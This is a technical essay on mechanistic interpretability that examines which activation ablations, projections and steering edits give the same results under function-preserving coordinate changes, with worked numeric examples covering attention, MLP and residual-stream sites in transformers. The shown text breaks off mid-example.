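# Which ablations, projections and steering interventions on activations survive a change of coordinates

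## Activations, coordinates and the interventions compared

A neural network computes its output in a sequence of layers, and the lists of numbers passed between layers are called its activations. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs, edit activations while the network runs and measure how the output changes. They replace an activation with another value (ablation), remove its component along one direction (projection), or add a vector to it (steering). The numbers they edit depend on the coordinate system that training happened to produce, and many other coordinate systems would give a network with exactly the same outputs.

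A network small enough to check by hand shows the problem. It takes two numbers u = (u₁, u₂), computes an activation x from them, and computes the output y from x:

x = (2u₁ + 3, u₂ + 2),  y = x₁ + 2x₂

A second network, its twin, computes

x′ = (2u₁ + u₂ + 3, u₂ + 1),  y = x′₁ + x′₂ + 3

Multiplying out either pair of formulas gives y = 2u₁ + 2u₂ + 7, so the outputs agree on every input.

| Input u | Activation x, original | Activation x′, twin | Output of both |
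|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (5, 2) | (5, 1) | 9 |
| (0, 1) | (3, 3) | (4, 2) | 9 |
| (−1, 0) | (1, 2) | (1, 1) | 5 |
| (0, −1) | (3, 1) | (2, 0) | 5 |

If we set the activation to zero in both networks, the original outputs 0 and the twin outputs 3. On the input (1, 0), a researcher would therefore measure the layer's contribution as nine units of output in the original and six in the twin, even though both networks compute the same function.

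This can happen in an ordinary network. *Riemannian metrics for neural networks I* (2013) describes a unit whose activation a runs from 0 to 1, and shows that the unit can send 1 − a instead without changing the network's output if its outgoing weights are negated and their old values are added to the next layer's biases. Setting the flipped unit to zero is equivalent to setting the original unit to 1.

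Two 2026 preprints show how much the effect of an edit can depend on the choice of coordinates. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, considers a matrix written as a product BA with r numbered inner coordinates. Deleting one numbered coordinate can change the product by any amount at or above its smallest nonzero singular value, depending on how the product is factored. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, tested an adapter, a small set of weight changes, that raises the accuracy of the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B at classifying sentiment from 0.525 to 0.945. Sweeney shuffled the model's internal coordinates and flipped some of their signs without changing its outputs. When the adapter was then copied over unchanged, accuracy was 0.622. When the adapter's coordinates were changed to match, accuracy was 0.944. An adapter edits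 weights rather than activations, but this failure has the same cause as the ablation problem.

### Sites, and the freedom to rewrite a network

An activation is the list of d numbers that a network computes at one place, called a site, for one input. We can treat this list as a point in d-dimensional space. In the example, d is 2 and there is only one site. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, has many sites.

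A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its input, and each layer adds to that list. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the update at layer l as

zˡ = zˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + mˡ

Here aˡ is the output of the attention sublayer, which brings in information from other tokens, and mˡ is the output of the MLP, a small two-layer network that works on one token at a time. The running values z are called the residual stream. A researcher can edit the residual stream, the attention output aˡ before the sum, or values inside a sublayer, such as an MLP's hidden layer or the queries and keys that an attention head multiplies to compute how much weight each token gets.

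The twin comes from a piece of elementary algebra. Suppose one layer multiplies its input u by a matrix W₁ and the next multiplies the result by W₂. For any invertible d × d matrix A,

W₂(W₁u) = (W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁u)

because A⁻¹A cancels. The brackets on the right describe a different network: its first layer has weights AW₁, its second has weights W₂A⁻¹, and the activation between them is Ax where it used to be x. The output is the same.

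Biases allow a shift as well. Let the new activation be x′ = Ax + t. The first layer produces the t by adding it to its bias, and the next layer takes it out again through its own bias, b₂′ = b₂ − W₂A⁻¹t:

W₂A⁻¹(Ax + t) + b₂ − W₂A⁻¹t = W₂x + b₂

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same rule for the bias. A change of activation coordinates with the neighbouring weights adjusted in this way is a reparametrization. The twin above has

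A = [1 1; 0 1],  t = (−2, −1)

(rows separated by a semicolon), so x′ = (x₁ + x₂ − 2, x₂ − 1). Its output weights are (1, 2)A⁻¹ = (1, 1) and its output bias is 3.

The derivation assumes that only linear maps and biases act on the activation on either side. If a nonlinear function or a normalization step also acts on it, fewer choices of A remain valid, and the architecture and the site determine which ones.

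### The interventions

In what follows x is the activation on the current input and the arrow gives what replaces it.

- Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros: x → 0.
- Mean ablation replaces it with its average μ over a reference set of inputs: x → μ.
- Resample ablation replaces it with the value that the network computes at the same site on another input ũ: x → x(ũ).
- Projecting out a direction v subtracts the part of the activation that lies along v, in the ordinary school-geometry sense of "along": x → x − v(vᵀx)/(vᵀv).
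- LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, removes all linearly readable information about a concept while moving the activations as little as possible. For a concept with two values it is x → x − δ · δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)/(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), where δ is the difference between the two groups' average activations and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the d numbers vary together (and which this form of the formula needs to be invertible).
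- Steering adds a fixed vector v with a strength α: x → x + αv.

Each formula leaves some choices to the experimenter. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation in its main experiments, but concedes that zero is an arbitrary value to the model and repeats the experiments with means taken over deliberately altered inputs. It also lists optimal ablation, which replaces the activation with the constant that minimizes the network's loss. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) does not ablate the first token position, because the activation there is the same for every input and so carries no information about it. For resample ablation, McGrath and colleagues drew replacements from 15 other prompts. Single replacements gave noisy results, and only the average over many brought the ablated layer's contribution close to zero.

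The projection formula extends from one direction to k directions. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) defines both steering and projection for a k-dimensional subspace. It uses steering, which adds the directions, to test whether they are sufficient to produce a behaviour, and projection, which removes them, as evidence on whether they are necessary for it.

### Equivariant edits and invariant results

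What would it mean to run "the same" intervention on two networks whose activations differ? The sensible reading is that an intervention is a recipe. "Replace the activation with its average" is one recipe, and a researcher with the twin would follow it by averaging the twin's activations. Write E for the edit that the recipe gives in the original network, E′ for the edit that it gives in the twin, and T(x) = Ax + t for the change of coordinates. The recipe is equivariant if editing first and changing coordinates afterwards leads to the same point as the reverse order:

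E′(T(x)) = T(E(x))

A quantity is invariant if it has the same value in every equivalent coordinate system. Let f stand for everything the original network computes after the site, and f′ for the same part of the twin, so that f′(T(x)) = f(x). If the recipe is equivariant, then the edited network's output is invariant:

f′(E′(T(x))) = f′(T(E(x)))  by equivariance
       = f(E(x))     by the definition of f′

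In the opening example, the result depends on whether the activation is set to zero before or after the change of coordinates. Setting it to zero first gives T(0) = (−2, −1), while changing coordinates first gives (0, 0).

The implication runs only one way. The twin's output is x′₁ + x′₂ + 3, so two different edits that land on points differing by (1, −1) give the same output. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026), a preprint that supplies much of the framework used here, therefore sets two separate requirements: the procedure that produces an object, such as a direction, must be equivariant, and the conclusion drawn from that object must be invariant. The paper does not settle for an invariant conclusion alone because researchers reuse the intermediate object, and a direction that gave the right answer by luck in one analysis may fail in the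 next.

### Displacements, linear functionals and the metric

The recipes have ingredients of different kinds, though a computer stores every one of them as d numbers. An activation is a point. A displacement is a difference between two activations, and under a reparametrization the shift cancels:

(Ax₂ + t) − (Ax₁ + t) = A(x₂ − x₁)

so a displacement v becomes Av. In the example, take the average activation over the two inputs with output 9 and subtract the average over the two with output 5. This difference-in-means vector is v = (4, 2.5) − (2, 1.5) = (2, 1) in the original network. The twin's activations give (4.5, 1.5) − (1.5, 0.5) = (3, 1), which is Av.

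A linear functional is a set of weights w that reads a number off an activation, as wᵀx + b. Linear probes, the simple classifiers that researchers train on activations to test whether they carry some piece of information, are linear functionals, and so is each row of the next layer's weight matrix. For the reading to stay the same, w must undo what A did:

w′ = A⁻ᵀw,  b′ = b − w′ᵀt

where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse. The pairing of the two is then invariant, since (A⁻ᵀw)ᵀ(Av) = wᵀv. The output weights w = (1, 2) applied to v = (2, 1) give 4, and in the twin (1, 1) applied to (3, 1) also gives 4: moving by the displacement raises the output from 5 to 9 in both.

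Using a probe's weights as a steering vector makes the intervention depend on the coordinates, even though the weights have the right number of entries. In the example, the original's researcher would push activations along (1, 2). The twin's researcher would push along (1, 1), which in the original's coordinates is A⁻¹(1, 1) = (0, 1), a different direction. Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, no rule that turns functionals into nonzero displacements commutes with every invertible A. This is because many choices of A leave w unchanged, such as a shear along the surfaces on which the reading is constant, or a stretch within those surfaces. Any displacement built from w alone would have to be unchanged by all of them, and only the zero vector is.

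A metric makes the conversion possible. It is a choice of inner product uᵀGv, where G is a symmetric positive-definite matrix, and it fixes lengths, angles and which vectors are perpendicular. Given G, the functional w corresponds to the displacement G⁻¹w. Most analyses use the identity matrix, G = I, without mentioning it. When the coordinates change by A, G becomes A⁻ᵀGA⁻¹. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) states this rule for networks' weights, and it holds equally for activations. Applying it to the identity gives the twin the metric [1 −1; −1 2]. The twin's researcher then converts (1, 1) into (3, 2), which equals A(1, 2), and the two agree again. The same rule matters in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026), which computes steering directions with a reference metric. The solution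 changes coordinates correctly if the reference metric does too, but replacing that metric with a new identity matrix after the change creates a different problem.

Cosine similarity, the usual score for whether two directions match, implicitly assumes the identity metric. The cosine between w and v is 0.80 in the original network and 0.89 in the twin. Shifts in trained networks can be of similar size. In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, another single-author preprint, Cain (2026) inserted an invertible matrix before the final classifier of a small network for handwritten digits and compensated in the classifier's weights. Every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine between pairs of activations changed by 0.13 on average. In a small image classifier it changed by 0.05. In both networks, the sets of ten nearest neighbours before and after the change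 had a Jaccard overlap (shared members divided by all distinct members of the two sets) of about 0.72, meaning that roughly eight of the ten neighbours were kept.

### Three families of coordinate change

The choice of allowed matrices A determines which coordinate changes an intervention must survive. Yao and colleagues use three nested families of matrices and allow any shift t with each.

| Family | Matrix A | What stays the same |
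|---|---|---|
| Isometries | a rotation or reflection (AᵀA = I) | distances, lengths of displacements, and everything in the rows below |
| Similarities | a rotation or reflection times one positive scale factor | angles between displacements, ratios of distances, and everything in the row below |
| Affine maps | any invertible matrix | straight lines, parallelism, spans, averages |

The twin in the example belongs only to the affine family. Its A takes the perpendicular displacements (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart, and it stretches v from length √5 to √10. T maps the average of the original's four activations, (3, 2), to the average of the twin's, (3, 1). Every affine map takes averages to averages in this way, because the average of Axᵢ + t is A times the average of the xᵢ, plus t. Displacements that span a plane still span a plane, and a displacement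 that is a linear combination of others remains one, with the same coefficients.

Isometries preserve the length of a displacement, but an isometry with a nonzero shift t does not preserve an activation's distance from zero, because t moves every activation while the zero point stays fixed. The cosine between two raw activations changes for the same reason. Subtracting the average activation from both first removes this effect.

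Isometries are the mildest of the three, but they still disturb quantities computed one coordinate at a time. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026), a single-author preprint, tests a method for counting the significant components in a set of activations. The method shuffles each coordinate's values independently across tokens and counts how many components of the real data exceed what the shuffled data produce. A rotation preserves the real data's covariance eigenvalues but redistributes variance among the coordinates, which changes the shuffled baseline. In a run that isolated this effect, the count changed for 1,141 of 1,200 texts, although the model's function had not changed. When Karasan reran the full procedure with new random seeds and no rotation, none of the 1,200 yes-or-no decisions based on it changed.

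Affine maps are the widest family of coordinate changes that an ordinary linear layer can absorb, because undoing a nonlinear map would take more than weights and a bias. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) arrives at the same family from the network's behaviour. It shows that, under standard nondegeneracy assumptions, two models that behave identically have final-layer activations related by an invertible affine map.

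A larger family of coordinate changes makes a stricter test, since an intervention that is equivariant under all affine maps is also equivariant under similarities and isometries. Researchers may therefore test against a larger family than they need. By Yao and colleagues' argument, though, the family must include every reparametrization that the network allows at the site, because otherwise a result can pass the test and still differ between two networks that compute the same function.

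## Which coordinate changes leave a network the same

Few sites in a transformer have only linear maps on both sides. Nonlinear functions and normalization steps rule out many choices of A and t, and the range of allowed choices differs even between sites in the same layer.

### Queries and keys

An attention head computes a query q = W_Q h + b_Q for the token that receives information and a key k = W_K h + b_K for every token that may supply it. Here h is the normalized residual stream at the token in question. The head scores each pair by qᵀk, up to a constant factor, and a softmax turns one query's scores into weights that add up to 1. Nothing else in the network uses q or k, so any invertible A can enter the queries if A⁻ᵀ enters the keys:

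(Aq)ᵀ(A⁻ᵀk) = qᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀk = qᵀk

*Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) states that attention scores stay the same when W_Q and b_Q are multiplied by A, and W_K and b_K by A⁻ᵀ. Keys change by the inverse transpose because a key acts as a linear functional on queries. No inner product on queries stays fixed under all these changes, even if A is limited to scalings cI. Yao and colleagues note that such an inner product would have to equal c² times itself for every positive c.

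A model with a key bias can also add a fixed vector s to every key without changing its attention weights. This adds the same amount, qᵀs, to all of one query's scores, which does not affect the softmax. The model cannot shift its queries this way, because that would add a different amount, sᵀk, for each key.

Many language models narrow this freedom with rotary position embedding (RoPE). RoPE groups a head's coordinates into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different frequency for each pair. The score becomes qᵀR(τ)k, where τ is the distance between the two tokens and R(τ) the resulting rotation. If the queries change by A and the keys by B, the scores stay the same only when

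AᵀR(τ)B = R(τ) for every distance τ

At τ = 0 this gives B = A⁻ᵀ, as before. Substituting that back shows that A⁻ᵀ must commute with every R(τ). When all the frequencies differ, the only maps that do so rotate each pair of coordinates and scale it by a positive factor. In the workshop abstract *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, Bento (2026) arrives at the same group as Yao and colleagues. In a head with 128 coordinates, the number of free parameters falls from 16,384 to 128. Shifting every key by the same vector s no longer leaves attention unchanged either, because qᵀR(τ)s varies with distance.

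The remaining coordinate changes can still alter the angles between vectors. For example, the keys (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1, 0) are perpendicular, but doubling the first pair of coordinates turns them into (2, 0, 1, 0) and (2, 0, −1, 0), which have a cosine similarity of 0.6.

This has a practical consequence for KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by deleting stored keys according to their cosine similarity. Yao and colleagues point out that two equivalent networks can delete different tokens under this rule. They do not dispute that the rule works well in practice, only that cosines among keys can explain why. For a head without RoPE they propose the distance

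d(k₁, k₂)² = (k₁ − k₂)ᵀΩ(k₁ − k₂)

where Ω is the average of qqᵀ over the head's actual queries. This is the mean squared change in score when one key stands in for the other. Under a reparametrization Ω becomes AΩAᵀ and the difference of keys becomes A⁻ᵀ(k₁ − k₂), so the changes cancel. They cancel under the smaller RoPE group as well.

### Values and head outputs

The head then averages the tokens' values, v = W_V h + b_V, using the attention weights pⱼ, and an output matrix W_O maps the average into the residual stream. Multiplying the values by an invertible matrix A and replacing W_O with W_O A⁻¹ leaves the head's output unchanged. RoPE does not restrict the choice of A, because it acts only on queries and keys. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, use this and other such changes to align two trained models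 before averaging their weights.

A shift is possible here because the attention weights add up to 1:

Σⱼ pⱼ(Avⱼ + t) = A(Σⱼ pⱼvⱼ) + t

The value bias supplies the shift t. The new output matrix turns t into the constant W_O A⁻¹t, which the layer subtracts through its output bias, so both biases must exist. When they do, a head with two-dimensional values allows the shear and the shift (−2, −1) from the opening example, which makes that example's twin legitimate. Part of the head's apparent contribution then moves into the layer's output bias, which is why a value bias makes zero ablation of a head ambiguous.

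In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values, so they must also share any change of coordinates applied to that set. *GaugeQuant* (2026) counts one free rotation of the values per shared set rather than per head. Reordering whole heads also leaves the layer's output unchanged, because the layer sums the heads' outputs. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, lists this permutation alongside the invertible maps inside each head. The head described in a finding about "head 7" may therefore have a different number in another network.

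### Hidden units of an MLP

An MLP's nonlinear function acts on each hidden unit separately, so reordering the units leaves the network's output the same if the incoming and outgoing weights are reordered to match. Other coordinate changes work only if a change made before the function can be undone after it, and which changes meet that condition depends on the function.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for every positive c. A twin can therefore multiply one unit's incoming weights and bias by c and divide its outgoing weights by c. It cannot mix units, because mixing before ReLU can give a different result from mixing after it. With the shear from the opening example, the inputs (1, −1) become (1, 0) after ReLU, and shearing leaves that unchanged. Shearing first gives (0, −1), which ReLU turns into (0, 0). A ReLU unit also cannot swap its two ends, as the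 unit running from 0 to 1 could by replacing a with 1 − a, because zero always means that the unit is off.

*Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) notes that GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, does not scale its output in proportion to its input. GELU(1) is about 0.84, while GELU(2) is about 1.95 rather than 1.68. Of the coordinate changes considered here, only reordering therefore leaves a GELU network the same.

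Many recent models use a gated MLP such as SwiGLU, which multiplies two hidden lists entry by entry:

output = W_down[Swish(W_gate h) ⊙ (W_up h)]

A gated unit's output is linear in its up branch, so multiplying one row of W_up by any nonzero c, including a negative one, and dividing the matching column of W_down by c leaves the network's function unchanged. The gate branch cannot be rescaled this way, because scaling the input to Swish does not simply scale its output. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) shows that rescaling W_gate alone changes the function. Reordering the units preserves the function if the gate, up and down matrices all follow the same order, as *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) specifies. Because c can be negative, the sign of a gated unit's activation has no meaning by itself. A unit reported to "fire positively" on some topic could have the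 opposite sign in an equivalent network.

One could also rotate the whole hidden layer just before W_down and put the inverse rotation into W_down. *GaugeQuant* notes that the weights cannot fully absorb this rotation, because in general no choice of gate and up matrices produces the rotated activations. The network would need an extra matrix, which would change its architecture.

### The residual stream

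Because each layer passes the old value of the residual stream along unchanged, the same A must apply in every layer:

Azˡ = Azˡ⁻¹ + A(aˡ + mˡ)

*Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) makes the contrast with attention heads, whose coordinates a twin can choose afresh in each layer.

Most of the restriction comes from normalization. RMSNorm divides an activation by the root mean square of its coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. With Γ for the diagonal matrix of gains and r(x) for the root mean square,

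N(x) = Γx / r(x)

A rotation or reflection Q leaves r(x) unchanged. For the twin, with its own gains Γ′, to satisfy N′(Qx) = QN(x), Γ′ must equal QΓQᵀ. That matrix has to be diagonal, because the network stores only one gain per coordinate. With gains 1 and 3, a rotation by 45 degrees gives [2 −1; −1 2], which is not diagonal. When all the gains differ, the only maps that satisfy this condition are signed permutations, which reorder the coordinates and may flip some of their signs.

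LayerNorm, the older form, subtracts the average of the coordinates before dividing, so flipping the signs of individual coordinates no longer leaves the network the same. For example, LayerNorm without gains turns (3, 1), which has average 2, into (1, −1). Flipping the second sign first gives (3, −1), which has average 1, and LayerNorm turns this into (1, −1) again instead of the (1, 1) we need.

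Sweeney proves the general result for transformers whose gains are kept as separate parameters. A LayerNorm transformer stays the same under permutations of the coordinates and under a sign flip applied to all of them at once. An RMSNorm transformer stays the same under all signed permutations, which can also flip the sign of each coordinate separately. Sweeney also proves that no other rotation or reflection works for RMSNorm, provided that no two coordinates have equal gains in every normalization step. Sweeney checked this condition on the stored gains of five public models. Single layers had up to 345 coordinates with tied gains, but no pair was tied in all layers.

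The numerical check covered seven models, from the small translation model T5-small to Llama-3.1-8B. Random changes from the permitted group moved no output logit (the raw score the model gives each candidate answer) by more than 1.28 × 10⁻⁴, which is rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic. Changes outside the group moved logits much more. Flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, moved a logit by 105.8. In a copy of TinyLlama to which Sweeney had added output biases, leaving those biases in the old coordinates moved a logit by 10.1.

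A twin need not keep its gains separate, however. RMSNorm's output goes into a linear map W, so the network can store WΓ there and set every gain to 1. Any rotation or reflection is then available:

(WΓQᵀ)(Qx) / r(x) = WΓx / r(x)

SliceGPT and QuaRot, two compression methods that Ashkboos and colleagues published in 2024, rely on this step. SliceGPT rotates the residual stream and then deletes rows and columns of the weights, and QuaRot rotates it so that the numbers fit into four bits. Li and Shen carry out the same conversion for LayerNorm, where the layers that write to the residual stream must also remove the average of the coordinates. They add one more freedom: multiplying the entire stream by a positive constant g, which the next normalization divides out again. (Strictly, the small constant that implementations add to avoid division by zero must be scaled to match.)

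By the standard that Yao and colleagues set, an analysis of the residual stream must survive every rotation, because the original network and its rotated copy have the same outputs and the same architecture. Setting all gains to 1 still leaves an ordinary RMSNorm transformer. Models that use one matrix both to embed tokens and to score them are a partial exception, since absorbing the last gains means the two uses need different matrices. Signed permutations are the right group for the narrower purpose of transferring objects indexed by coordinate. Sweeney proves that only signed permutations always turn an edit that zeroes named coordinates into another edit of that kind. Any other rotation turns it, for some choice of coordinates, into a projection along directions that mix many of them.

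| Site | Allowed changes | Zero fixed? | Angles fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries, no RoPE | any invertible map per head, with the inverse transpose on the keys | yes | no |
| Keys, no RoPE | the same, plus a shift if there is a key bias | only without a key bias | no |
| Queries and keys, RoPE | a rotation and a positive factor for each pair of coordinates | yes | no |
| Values and head outputs | any invertible map per head, plus a shift if there are value and output biases | only without the shift | no |
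| ReLU hidden units | reordering, a positive factor per unit | yes | no |
| GELU hidden units | reordering | yes | yes |
| Gated hidden units | reordering, a nonzero factor per unit | yes | no |
| Residual stream, LayerNorm, gains kept | reordering, one common sign, one common factor | yes, except along (1, …, 1) | yes, after subtracting each activation's own average |
| Residual stream, RMSNorm, gains kept | reordering, a sign per coordinate, one common factor | yes | yes |
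| Residual stream, gains absorbed | any rotation or reflection, one common factor | yes | yes |

The exception in the LayerNorm row exists because LayerNorm subtracts the average of the coordinates. If a model reads the residual stream only through LayerNorm, adding the same number to every coordinate does not change its outputs. A coordinate change can therefore shift the origin along that one direction without changing the result of setting the stream to zero.

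### Equal outputs without an equal architecture

Every change in the table keeps the architecture. A stricter test could require an intervention to survive any change that keeps the outputs, even if the rewritten network needs an extra part. Mazaheri (2026) works through such a case in the preprint *Gathered, Not Admitted*, where the residual stream after each layer l is multiplied by a positive number aₗ that differs between layers. Normalization removes this factor wherever a layer reads the stream. But the stream that layer l carries forward still has the scale aₗ₋₁, so the network has to multiply it by aₗ/aₗ₋₁. An ordinary transformer has no parameter for this, and Mazaheri says the result is not the same architecture.

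The test scaled the residual stream of Qwen3.5-9B by 1 before layer 20 and by 2 from layer 20 on. No logit changed by more than 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. Mazaheri also measured the average derivative of the final residual stream with respect to the stream at earlier layers, which some interpretability methods use to read intermediate activations. This derivative doubled at layer 19 and did not change at layer 20, as the algebra predicts, because the scaling doubled the final and layer-20 streams but not the layer-19 stream. The check needs 32-bit arithmetic because, in the 16-bit format that many models run in, accumulated rounding alone produced a drift of about 3 percent.

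Whether the residual stream grows with depth depends on which coordinate changes are allowed. Changes that preserve the architecture scale the lengths at every layer by the same factor g, so the ratio of lengths between two layers stays the same. If a change only has to preserve the network's outputs, it can scale each layer differently, and the ratio can take any positive value.

A still wider standard asks what separately trained networks share when they agree on every output. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2021), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, answered this for the last layer of a large class of models, which includes next-token predictors. Let f(x) be the final activation on a text x, and g(y) the vector of weights that scores the token y. The model assigns y a probability proportional to exp(f(x)ᵀg(y)). Suppose a second model, with f̃ and g̃, assigns the same probabilities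 everywhere. Taking the logarithm and subtracting the result for a reference token y₀ removes the normalizing constant:

f(x)ᵀ(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f̃(x)ᵀ(g̃(y) − g̃(y₀))

Now choose d tokens whose differences g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent. Let L be the matrix with these differences as columns, and let L̃ be the matrix for the same tokens in the second model. Then Lᵀf(x) = L̃ᵀf̃(x) for every x. If L̃ is also invertible, then f̃(x) = L̃⁻ᵀLᵀf(x), so the same invertible linear map relates the two models' activations for every text. If the models also have a bias for each token, the map includes a constant shift and is therefore affine.

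The condition on the tokens can fail, for instance when the vectors g(y) do not vary in every direction. The outputs then do not determine the part of f(x) that is orthogonal to every difference between token vectors. In *All or None*, Marconato and colleagues (2024) drop the condition and characterize what the outputs still determine. They show that, under suitable conditions, a linear pattern holds either in all models with the same output distribution or in none. An example of such a pattern is the displacement from "easy" to "easiest" being parallel to the one from "lucky" to "luckiest".

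This standard allows maps that no ordinary transformer could implement by adjusting its weights. For example, RMSNorm with all gains equal to 1 always produces activations of the same length, and a shear would give them different lengths. The matrix that Cain inserted before the classifier was a change of this kind.

A researcher who adopts the architecture's own symmetries as the standard may report angles between residual-stream directions, and lengths relative to other lengths in the same stream, without claiming that another training run would give the same angles. A claim about every model with the same outputs can't use angles, at least at the last layer. It can use only parallelism, spans and the values of linear functionals. The theorem requires exactly equal probabilities, which separately trained models do not have in practice, and it covers only the last layer. Two networks can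 agree on every output while their middle layers compute different things that no linear map relates.

### Stating the group along with the claim

Because the answer depends on the site and the standard, Yao and colleagues proposed in September 2026 that a claim about activations should name four things: the group of coordinate changes under which it is supposed to hold, the object it is about, the procedure that produces the object, and the predicate, which is what the researcher asserts. In the claim that the difference-in-means vectors for two concepts are nearly perpendicular, the objects are two displacements, the procedure is subtraction of averages, and the predicate is a cosine near zero. The procedure survives every affine map, but only similarities preserve the cosine. The claim is therefore sound in an RMSNorm residual stream, whereas the same cosine computed on a head's queries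 depends on the arbitrary coordinates of the weights.

Their audit sorts common quantities by the largest family of changes that each one survives.

| Largest family | Quantities |
|---|---|
| Affine maps | the number of dimensions that centred activations occupy; spans; whether one subspace contains or meets another; canonical correlations between two sets of activations |
| Similarities | cosines and angles; the leading principal components; effective rank; nearest neighbours; linear CKA, a similarity score for two sets of activations |
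| Isometries | lengths and distances; the size of an intervention; the squared error with which a learned dictionary of directions reconstructs activations |
| Reordering and sign flips of a dictionary's own coefficients | the penalty that keeps most of those coefficients at zero |

Comparing this with the table of sites shows which rows apply at each site. Only the first row applies to queries, keys without RoPE, and values. The first two apply to the RMSNorm residual stream, because its overall scale is free. A steering strength given only as a length therefore needs something to compare it with.

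An analysis with several steps is generally only as robust to coordinate changes as its least robust step. Yao and colleagues give the example of SVCCA, a method for comparing two networks. Its first stage discards the directions with the least variance, and which directions those are depends on the coordinates. Its second stage, canonical correlation, gives the same result under any invertible linear map, but it cannot recover the directions that the first stage discarded.

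A researcher could pass the test by declaring a very small group of coordinate changes. Yao and colleagues accept this, and say that a claim's strength depends on the largest group under which it holds. The architecture sets the minimum group. They answer the complaint that their scheme only relabels analysts' existing assumptions with the example of a dispute over whether unrelated concepts have perpendicular directions. Park and colleagues specify an inner product under which they do. Golechha and colleagues object that near-perpendicular directions are common in high dimensions anyway, and that rescaling by the covariance can produce them. Stating the inner product at least makes clear what the two sides disagree about.

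The more serious objection is that training returns one particular set of weights, so its angles and lengths are facts about a network the researcher actually has, even if equivalent networks exist. Yao and colleagues agree, but reply that these are facts about the weights and the training procedure that produced them, not about the function the network computes. Anyone who wants to attribute such a fact to more than a single run must show that it recurs across random seeds and training runs, which Yao and colleagues say researchers rarely do.

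The reply seems right for general claims, but it doesn't answer the objection for someone who only wants to steer one model. Some evidence also suggests that training does not pick coordinates at random. Among eight public models, Kim found that factors between 0.837 and 1.077 were enough to equalize the sizes of paired weight matrices, such as a head's query and key weights. That range is narrow, given that any positive factor would leave the outputs unchanged. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, would push paired matrices toward equal size, because for a given product the penalty is smallest when their sizes match. But the weights that people download have sometimes been changed after training. Kim lists compression tools that equalize weight ranges between layers, move scale from activations into weights, or rotate the residual stream. If a model has been processed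 by one of these tools, some of its geometry comes from the tool.

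## Testing an intervention in two equivalent networks

All the interventions described so far fit one formula. The edit measures the activation x from a baseline b, multiplies the difference by a matrix P, and adds a displacement v:

E(x) = b + P(x − b) + v

If P = 0 and v = 0, the edit replaces every activation with b, as in zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation. If P = I, the baseline b cancels and the edit is steering, x + v, where v includes the strength α. In projection and LEACE, v = 0 and P removes one direction. The formula doesn't cover some edits, such as steering followed by rescaling the activation to its original length, but the test described below works for them too.

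### How the ingredients must change

A researcher who follows the same recipe in the twin obtains b′, P′ and v′. Equivariance requires E′(T(x)) = T(E(x)) for every x. Written out, the two sides are

E′(T(x)) = b′ + P′(Ax + t − b′) + v′
T(E(x)) = A(b + P(x − b) + v) + t

They agree for every x only if the matrices multiplying x are equal, P′A = AP, which means P′ = APA⁻¹. The remaining constants then have to satisfy

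(I − P′)(b′ − (Ab + t)) + (v′ − Av) = 0

The choices b′ = Ab + t and v′ = Av solve this equation. Other choices can solve it too, but they write the same edit in different symbols, because only one edit of the twin's activations can match E. For example, b′ may differ from Ab + t by any displacement that P′ leaves unchanged. A recipe is therefore equivariant exactly when it produces

b′ = Ab + t,  P′ = APA⁻¹,  v′ = Av

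or an equivalent way of writing that edit. For steering only v′ = Av matters. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* carries this case one layer further and shows that the next layer's activation, after its nonlinear function, is identical in both networks.

To remove a single direction, the matrix needs two vectors:

P = I − uwᵀ/(wᵀu)

The edit computes wᵀ(x − b), the difference between what w reads at x and at b, and subtracts the multiple of u that cancels it. Afterwards w reads the same value on every input. So w fixes what the edit measures, and u fixes the direction in which the activation moves. In the twin's coordinates,

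APA⁻¹ = I − (Au)(A⁻ᵀw)ᵀ/(wᵀu)

which means that u has to change as a displacement and w as a linear functional. Their lengths are irrelevant, since any factor on either vector cancels. Ordinary projection uses one vector for both jobs. LEACE uses u = δ and w = Σ⁻¹δ, and because the twin's covariance is AΣAᵀ, its w comes out as A⁻ᵀw without any correction.

### Seven interventions on one activation

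Suppose the activations at some site come from two equally likely classes, with averages (4, 2) and (2, 2). The overall average is μ = (3, 2), the difference between the class averages is δ = (2, 0), and the covariance matrix is Σ = [2 1; 1 2]. The rest of the network computes y = x₁ + x₂. We edit the activation (5, 4), whose output is 9.

The twin has A = [1 1; 0 1] and t = (1, −3), so that

x′ = (x₁ + x₂ + 1, x₂ − 3),  y = x′₁ − 1

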